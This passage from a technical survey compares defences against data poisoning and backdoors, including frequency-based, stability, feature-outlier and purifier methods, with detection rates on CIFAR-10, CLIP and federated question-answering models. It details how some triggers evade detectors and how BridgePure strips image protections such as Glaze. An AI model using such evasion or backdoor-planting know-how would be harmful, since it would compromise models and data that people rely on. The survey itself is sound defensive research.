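In one CIFAR-10 test, malicious participants planted a backdoor that worked 100% of the time without a defence and 0% with FreqFed. Accuracy with FreqFed was 91.9%, against 92.1% with no attack. FreqFed also stopped attacks meant to make the model inaccurate. The strongest of these cut CIFAR-10 accuracy to 10.0%, and FreqFed restored it to 77.1%. FreqFed needs a majority of honest participants, because otherwise the largest cluster may be the malicious one.

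FreqFed fails more seriously when honest participants hold poisoned data. *ProtegoFed* tested this by spreading poisoned question-and-answer examples evenly over 25 participants. Every set of weights then carried the backdoor, so there was no clean majority to select, and the attack still succeeded at least 93% of the time in 13 of 16 tests. Running GraCeFul separately on each participant's data helped more, but on WebQA it found only 68% to 83% of the poison, and the backdoors still worked between 30% and 80% of the time.

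ProtegoFed lets participants share a summary of their clean data. Each one clusters the DCTs of its examples' gradients and sends the server the average of the largest cluster. The server clusters these averages, so that a few heavily poisoned participants do not distort the result, and sends back a single reference point. Each participant then repeats the clustering with that point included and keeps only the examples in the same cluster as the point. If the data do not divide clearly, the participant treats all of them as clean. The method found 92% to 100% of the poisoned examples and reduced attack success to 0% in all 16 tests.

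ProtegoFed's published equations, however, keep every DCT coefficient. The transform therefore preserves the distances between gradients, and leaving it out should give the same clusters, apart from rounding and randomness in the algorithms. The gain over GraCeFul must come from the shared reference point and the other changes to the clustering.

### Is the poison at low frequencies?

Image detectors usually use high frequencies to find poison, while the methods for text and model updates mostly use low ones. These approaches do not conflict, because their frequencies measure different things. MuScleLoRA's low frequencies describe a function that gives many inputs the same output, while GraCeFul's and FreqFed's describe patterns across numbered weights.

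FreqFed uses low-frequency coefficients because they hold most of the energy in the weights and because networks tend to learn low frequencies first, which is known as the frequency principle. The GraCeFul paper gives only the concentration of energy and the size of the gradients as reasons for keeping the low frequencies. The frequency principle would not justify that choice in either method, because it concerns the function that a network computes. Swapping two neurons, along with their connections, changes the DCT of the weights but not the function, so a network can compute a slowly varying function with weights in almost any order. FreqFed can still compare participants because they all start from the same model, which keeps their neurons in matching positions.

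FreqFed stopped a backdoor attack on speaker recognition, as it did with backdoors in images, word prediction and network traffic. The attacker put the trigger at low audio frequencies, and Fereidooni and colleagues suggest that this made the poisoned weights stand out at low frequencies too. That inference is similarly unsupported, because a low pitch in a recording has no evident connection with slow variation across a numbered list of weights.

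Their best evidence that low frequencies matter comes from an attacker who knows the defence. After each pass through the data, this attacker replaced the low-frequency coefficients of the poisoned weights, an eighth of the total, with clean ones, trying to push the backdoor into the rest. The backdoor then worked 0% of the time even with no defence, so the attacker could not plant it without changing those coefficients. But repeatedly resetting any eighth of the coefficients might disrupt a backdoor. Resetting an equal number of randomly chosen coefficients would show whether the low frequencies matter.

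## How do frequency-based defences compare with spatial and statistical ones?

Frequency-based defences usually have fewer requirements than other kinds, because a defender can compute a spectrum without labels or a trained model. They also worked best against the checkerboard, a faint trigger that got past nearly every other defence. Other methods do better against warped images and several older kinds of unlearnable example. The evidence comes mostly from separate experiments. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, compared 13 poison detectors on the same attacks, but none was frequency-based.

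### Small patches and stable predictions

Spatial methods work with the pixels and the model's predictions. For each class, Neural Cleanse, for example, searches for the smallest patch that makes the model choose that class, and it flags the model if one class needs a much smaller patch than the rest. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) describes Cognitive Distillation, which searches a single image for the smallest part that keeps the model's output the same. Both methods suit compact triggers. The checkerboard trigger covers the whole picture, and Yang and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse gave their backdoored CIFAR-10 model an anomaly score of 0.96, well below the threshold of 2.

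Other methods test whether a prediction survives changes to the image. STRIP blends the image with $N$ clean ones and averages the entropy of the model's predictions:

$$H(x)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_k p_k(x_n)\log p_k(x_n),$$

where $p_k(x_n)$ is the probability of class $k$ for the $n$th blend. A clean picture usually gives uncertain predictions once another picture covers it. If the entropy stays close to zero, something in the image is probably forcing the answer. SCALE-UP multiplies all the pixel values by 2, 3 and so on, clips them to the valid range, and counts how often the label stays the same. The multiplication strengthens a faint trigger along with the picture, so a triggered image tends to keep its label.

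RPP, short for randomized probability perturbation, adds Gaussian noise $\epsilon_j$ to the image $J$ times and averages the largest change in any class probability:

$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\max_k\big|p_k(x)-p_k(x+\epsilon_j)\big|.$$

The defender flags images with unusually low scores, using 100 clean images to set the threshold. Three noisy copies per image are enough. On one A100 graphics processor, training the CIFAR-10 model takes about 10 minutes, and scoring 50,000 images takes another 14 minutes at the published speed.

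All three stability tests need a model that has already learned the backdoor. When Lin and colleagues ran RPP, it caught 88.1% of the poison on a model trained for 20 passes through the data and 98.5% after 100 passes.

RPP is called "certified" because of a theorem stating that it must catch any trigger above a certain size. The proof shows only that a poisoned image with a low score must have a trigger at least that large, not that every trigger of that size produces a low score. The theory also limits the expected false-alarm rate to about 6%. The rate stayed within that limit when the calibration and test images came from one held-out set, but it reached 19.6% in the tests against attacks. A possible reason is that the model had trained on the suspect images but not on the calibration images, and so responded differently to the two sets.

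### Outliers among a model's features

Just before its final layer, a network turns each image into a list of features, often several hundred numbers. Statistical methods look for unusual groups among these lists. Spectral Signatures has four steps:

1. For each class, take the feature vectors $R(x_i)$ of its training images and subtract their mean $\bar R$.
2. Put the centred vectors in the rows of a matrix and find its top right singular vector $v$, the direction in which the features vary most.
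3. Score each image by $\big(v\cdot(R(x_i)-\bar R)\big)^2$.
4. Remove the images with the highest scores, usually 1.5 times as many as the expected number of poisoned images, and train again.

The method assumes that the poison causes most of the variation along $v$. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the images in a class carry a trigger that shifts their features by $\Delta$, and the features otherwise have covariance $\Sigma$. The covariance of the whole class is then

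$$\Sigma+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^\top.$$

If clean features barely vary in the direction of $\Delta$, the poison determines $v$ only when $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\|\Delta\|^2$ exceeds the largest variance of clean features in any direction. With 10% of the class poisoned, the length of the shift must be more than 3.3 times the standard deviation of clean features in the direction where they vary most. With 20 of 5,000 images poisoned, it must be more than about 16 times that standard deviation.

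The method also discards many clean images by design. The defender doesn't know which class the attacker chose, so step 4 applies to every class. A defender who allows for 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10 removes 750 from each of the ten classes, or 7,500 in all. At least 7,000 of those are clean, which is 14% of the clean data.

Activation clustering divides the features of each class into two clusters and treats a small, distinct cluster as poison. It fails if the poisoned images are scattered among the clean ones.

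Hayase and colleagues proposed SPECTRE in 2021 to fix the weakness in Spectral Signatures. SPECTRE estimates the mean and covariance of the clean features with statistics that a minority of outliers can't distort much, then rescales the features so that clean images vary equally in every direction. The squared size of the shift becomes $\Delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\Delta$. Yang and colleagues used the same measure of separability to design the checkerboard, but they applied it to pixels instead of features. After rescaling, a shift that was small compared with the natural variation can stand out. SPECTRE still works only if the poison is a minority of the class and the estimates are accurate.

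Beatrix multiplies pairs of features to record which ones tend to be active together. It assumes that a trigger disturbs these correlations even if it hardly changes the average features. It learns the normal range from about 30 clean images per class, and tests whether a class looks like a mixture of two populations.

Most of these methods compare images within a class, so they need labels. CLIP, which learns from pictures and captions, has no classes, and an attacker can plant a backdoor in it by poisoning 0.01% of the data. Huang and colleagues found that the poisoned images had unusually few near neighbours in CLIP's feature space. One of their scores, the simplified local outlier factor, compares the distance from an image $q$ to its $k$th nearest neighbour with the same distance for each of its neighbours $o$:

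$$\mathrm{SLOF}_k(q)=\frac1k\sum_{o\in \mathrm{NN}_k(q)}\frac{k\text{-dist}(q)}{k\text{-dist}(o)}.$$

A score of 2 means that $q$ is, on average, about twice as far from its neighbours as they are from the images around them. This kind of detector can clean a dataset of millions of images in 15 minutes on four A100 processors. It also found what appears to be an accidental backdoor in CC3M, a public collection of captioned images.

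### Methods that use the training process

ASSET uses about 1,000 trusted images to make a model's loss differ between clean and poisoned images. It trains the model to have a low loss on the trusted images and a high loss on the suspect ones. These two aims largely cancel out for clean suspect images, but the loss on poisoned images should rise because the trusted set contains nothing like them.

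PoisonSpot, which is meant for clean-label backdoors, records how each training example changes the model's most sensitive weights and compares these changes with those from clean data. It relies on poisoned examples changing the weights in a recognisably different way.

### Detection rates on the same attacks

Lin and colleagues tested their 13 detectors on a balanced version of CIFAR-10. Each cell in the table gives the detection rate followed by the false-alarm rate. SIG uses regular stripes, WaNet warps the picture, and Narcissus is a clean-label attack with an optimised trigger.

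| Detector | BadNets | Blend | SIG | WaNet | Narcissus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | 93.1%, 5.6% | 91.8%, 4.9% | 61.0%, 20.1% | 59.6%, 8.8% | 12.1%, 8.5% |
| Activation clustering | 97.8%, 2.8% | 96.4%, 5.7% | 78.9%, 10.4% | 23.1%, 10.6% | 9.3%, 26.7% |
| STRIP | 98.5%, 10.3% | 84.4%, 15.6% | 94.3%, 22.1% | 13.3%, 29.9% | 0.0%, 0.8% |
| SCALE-UP | 100%, 19.3% | 77.1%, 20.1% | 98.8%, 32.3% | 84.2%, 19.9% | 67.3%, 19.5% |
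| ASSET | 89.9%, 17.8% | 83.1%, 16.0% | 86.7%, 20.0% | 93.0%, 11.7% | 92.1%, 4.3% |
| RPP | 98.5%, 5.9% | 98.8%, 6.1% | 98.5%, 3.2% | 93.7%, 6.5% | 96.1%, 19.6% |

The paper does not give the poisoning rate for these results, though it uses 0.3% in several other tests. It reports only that every attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. The BadNets trigger was also a chessboard pattern instead of the usual small square, so the 93.1% for Spectral Signatures is not directly comparable with the results of Zeng and colleagues, who caught 90.5% of white squares using the DCT and 1.38% using raw pixels.

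The methods differ most clearly on Narcissus. Activation clustering flagged clean images almost three times as often as poisoned ones, while ASSET caught 92.1% of the poisoned images with its lowest false-alarm rate in the table. TellTale, which analyses training losses, caught 96% of Narcissus images in a separate test.

Frequency-based detectors fall furthest behind on warped images. FREAK and the image-only classifier did little better than guessing on WaNet, whereas ASSET and RPP both caught about 93%. The test conditions differed, but probably not by enough to explain so large a gap.

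Unequal class sizes weaken many of the statistical methods. Lin and colleagues made one CIFAR-10 class 100 times as large as each of the other nine and gave the poisoned images the large class's label. Spectral Signatures then caught 29.7% of the BadNets images, activation clustering caught 39.2%, and ASSET caught none. RPP caught all of them, with a false-alarm rate of 9.2%. An image-only frequency classifier should also avoid this problem, because an image's score doesn't depend on how many others share its label, but its false alarms could still remove much of a small class.

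### The checkerboard

Yang and colleagues tested 19 published defences on their checkerboard, using 20 poisoned CIFAR-10 images that kept their correct labels. PoisonSpot caught one of the 20 poisoned images and wrongly flagged 73.84% of the clean ones. Flagging images at random at that rate would have caught about 15 of the 20. PoisonSpot also used more than 100 gigabytes of memory, so the researchers could not run it on their larger ImageNet subset.

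Beatrix gave the target class an anomaly score of 1.30, far below its threshold of 7.39. Spectral Signatures caught none of the poison and had a false-alarm rate of 15%. ASSET caught 25% of it but also flagged 38.53% of the clean images. IBD-PSC, which scales a model's internal parameters instead of the pixels, flagged 2.7% of triggered test images and 5.15% of clean ones.

FREAK caught about half of the triggered images. Among the detectors with published flagging rates for both triggered and clean images, only FREAK flagged triggered images more often than clean ones. But it examined triggered test images instead of the 20 training images, so the comparison with Spectral Signatures or PoisonSpot is not exact.

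The chessboard pattern itself can't explain why Spectral Signatures failed, since the method caught 93.1% of chessboard images in the tests by Lin and colleagues. Those images had wrong labels, and there may have been many more of them than in the case where the method failed. With only 20 poisoned images in a class of 5,000, their features would have to shift by about 16 standard deviations for the method to detect them. Yang and colleagues found that the features of poisoned and clean images largely overlapped.

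They also report that FLARE, which looks for dense clusters of poison, found nothing. According to them, the poisoned images were too scattered to form a cluster, so FLARE treated them as harmless noise. The density score that Huang and colleagues used on CLIP instead flags isolated images as suspicious. It might do better here, but neither group tested it on the checkerboard.

No published test seems to have run a detector tuned to the checkerboard on the training set. Yang and colleagues' notch filter already measures how strongly each image matches the pattern, and this measurement could serve as a detection score. In a CIFAR-10 image with a brightness standard deviation of 60 levels and a spectrum that follows the $1/f^2$ law, the natural checkerboard component would typically be about 0.6 levels, while the trigger adds as much as 10. A simple threshold should therefore find nearly all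 the poisoned images, with false alarms mainly on images with strong pixel-level texture. However, the defender would have to know the pattern, and an attacker could switch to another one.

Filtering does not require that knowledge, and removing a few DCT frequencies nearly stopped the original attack. Anti-backdoor learning, which tries to isolate and unlearn the poison during training, left the success rate at 97.63%. Yang and colleagues did not report how the statistical detectors did against the coarser checkerboard, which got past the filter.

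### Filters and learned purifiers

A purifier is a model that tries to restore the original image. The purifier D-VAE learns to separate the perturbation from the image with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short code and rebuilds it. *BridgePure* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) states that D-VAE needs no data beyond the protected images.

Cai and colleagues purified fully poisoned CIFAR-10 data with D-VAE before training. The resulting models were 91.42% accurate when the poison was error-minimising noise (EMN) and 91.20% accurate when it was the simple separable patterns called LSP. Combining the low-pass filter with strong JPEG compression left accuracy about nine points lower in both cases. D-VAE also did less harm to clean images. A model trained on clean data purified with D-VAE was 93.29% accurate, compared with 82.24% for one trained on clean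 data that had been filtered and compressed.

The order reversed for FUSE, the perturbation that spreads across the spectrum. The low-pass filter and strong JPEG together reached 54.56%, while the specialised methods AN-SDA and D-VAE reached 25.07% and 12.23%, the latter barely better than guessing. Cai and colleagues conclude that FUSE resists defences that don't use frequency, but they don't explain why D-VAE fails. A purifier has to separate the perturbation from the image, whereas JPEG reduces the detail in both without separating them.

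They also tested orthogonal projection, a statistical treatment. It fits a linear classifier to the poisoned images, then removes from each image the directions the classifier uses. This suits perturbations that a linear classifier can separate easily. Accuracy reached 87.99% with LSP but only 13.03% with autoregressive perturbations and 10.50% with FUSE.

BridgePure needs access to the tool that made the perturbations. The user collects a small set of unprotected pictures similar to the protected ones, such as images the owner posted before using the tool or photographs other people took at the same event. The user runs them through the tool to get pairs of original and protected images, then trains a diffusion model on the pairs to reverse the change. When there are few pairs, adding Gaussian noise to the protected images helps prevent the model from memorising them.

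Wang and colleagues tested BridgePure on nine kinds of unlearnable example, all older than FUSE, and report that it can restore accuracy almost to its unprotected level. It also works against Glaze, which protects artists' styles. BridgePure's user doesn't need to know how a protection tool works, because public protection services will process anyone's pictures. Someone cleaning a poisoned dataset usually has no such access, since the attacker has no reason to share the program that added the trigger.

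### What each family needs

| Family | Needs | Main cost | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on image spectra | Clean images | False alarms on new sources of images | Patches, watermarks, most blended images | Warping, smooth triggers |
| Low-pass filter or JPEG | Only the images | Lower accuracy on clean data | Fine checkerboard; with strong JPEG, many unlearnable examples | Coarser checkerboard, much of FUSE |
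| FREAK | Backdoored model, 160 clean images | Gradients for every image | Triggers at chosen frequencies | Warping, most blended images |
| STRIP, SCALE-UP and RPP | Backdoored model; clean images for STRIP and RPP | Several predictions per image | Triggers that dominate the prediction | Warping and Narcissus, for STRIP |
| Spectral Signatures, activation clustering, SPECTRE and Beatrix | Trained model, labels; clean images for Beatrix | A training run, then analysis of each class | Plentiful poison with wrong labels | Narcissus for the first two; checkerboard for Spectral Signatures and Beatrix |
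| Local density in feature space | Trained model | Neighbour search over the whole dataset | Rare backdoor images in CLIP data | Not tested on the checkerboard |
| ASSET and PoisonSpot | Labels, clean images | Extra training; over 100 GB of memory for PoisonSpot | Narcissus and warping, for ASSET | Most checkerboard images |
| D-VAE | Labels | Training a generative model | Older unlearnable examples | FUSE |
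| BridgePure | Similar unprotected images, access to the protection tool | Training a diffusion model | Nine older kinds of unlearnable example | Poison from a private tool |

### Does combining them help?

Abbasi and colleagues recommend layered defences, because a method that works on one kind of attack often fails on another. Results from Lin and colleagues imply that a defender who removes every image flagged by either Spectral Signatures or ASSET would catch at least 93.1% of the BadNets images and 92.1% of the Narcissus images, but the false-alarm rate for BadNets would be between 17.8% and 23.4%. Removing only the images that both methods flag would lower that rate to about 1% if the methods' errors were independent, but would catch at most 12.1% of the Narcissus images.

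Frequency-based and feature-based detectors should make fairly different mistakes, since the first tend to flag finely textured pictures and the second flag unusual members of a class. Combining them could also make it harder for an attacker to evade both. The coarser checkerboard that survived blurring used 100 poisoned images instead of 20. In a class of 5,000, that lowers the feature shift that Spectral Signatures needs from about 16 standard deviations to about 7, so the larger attack would be easier to find, though it might still escape.

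Some defences could interfere with each other when combined. Compressing the images before running a spectrum classifier may erase the high-frequency traces it detects. Running the classifier on the original files and then filtering the remaining images avoids this. The same order would suit a feature-based detector if the filter weakens a trigger without removing it, because a model trained on the filtered images would learn a less distinctive backdoor.

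### Is there a common benchmark?

None of these comparisons covers all the families of defence. Lin and colleagues tested detectors on ten backdoors but included no frequency-based method and no filters. Yang and colleagues tested 19 defences and several filters against only one attack, and FREAK was the only frequency-based detector they included. Cai and colleagues compared filters with purifiers on unlearnable examples, which have no trigger for a backdoor detector to find. None of the three comparisons included SPECTRE.

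Even the methods that appear in more than one paper were tested under different conditions. ASSET caught about 90% of the chessboard images in one paper and 25% of the checkerboard images in another, with different labels and possibly very different amounts of poison. Abbasi and colleagues list the lack of standard benchmarks across vision tasks, such as classification and object detection, as an open problem. Within image classification, a useful first step would be to test a spectrum classifier and a JPEG filter on the ten attacks that Lin and colleagues used, state the poisoning rate, and retrain the model after each defence.
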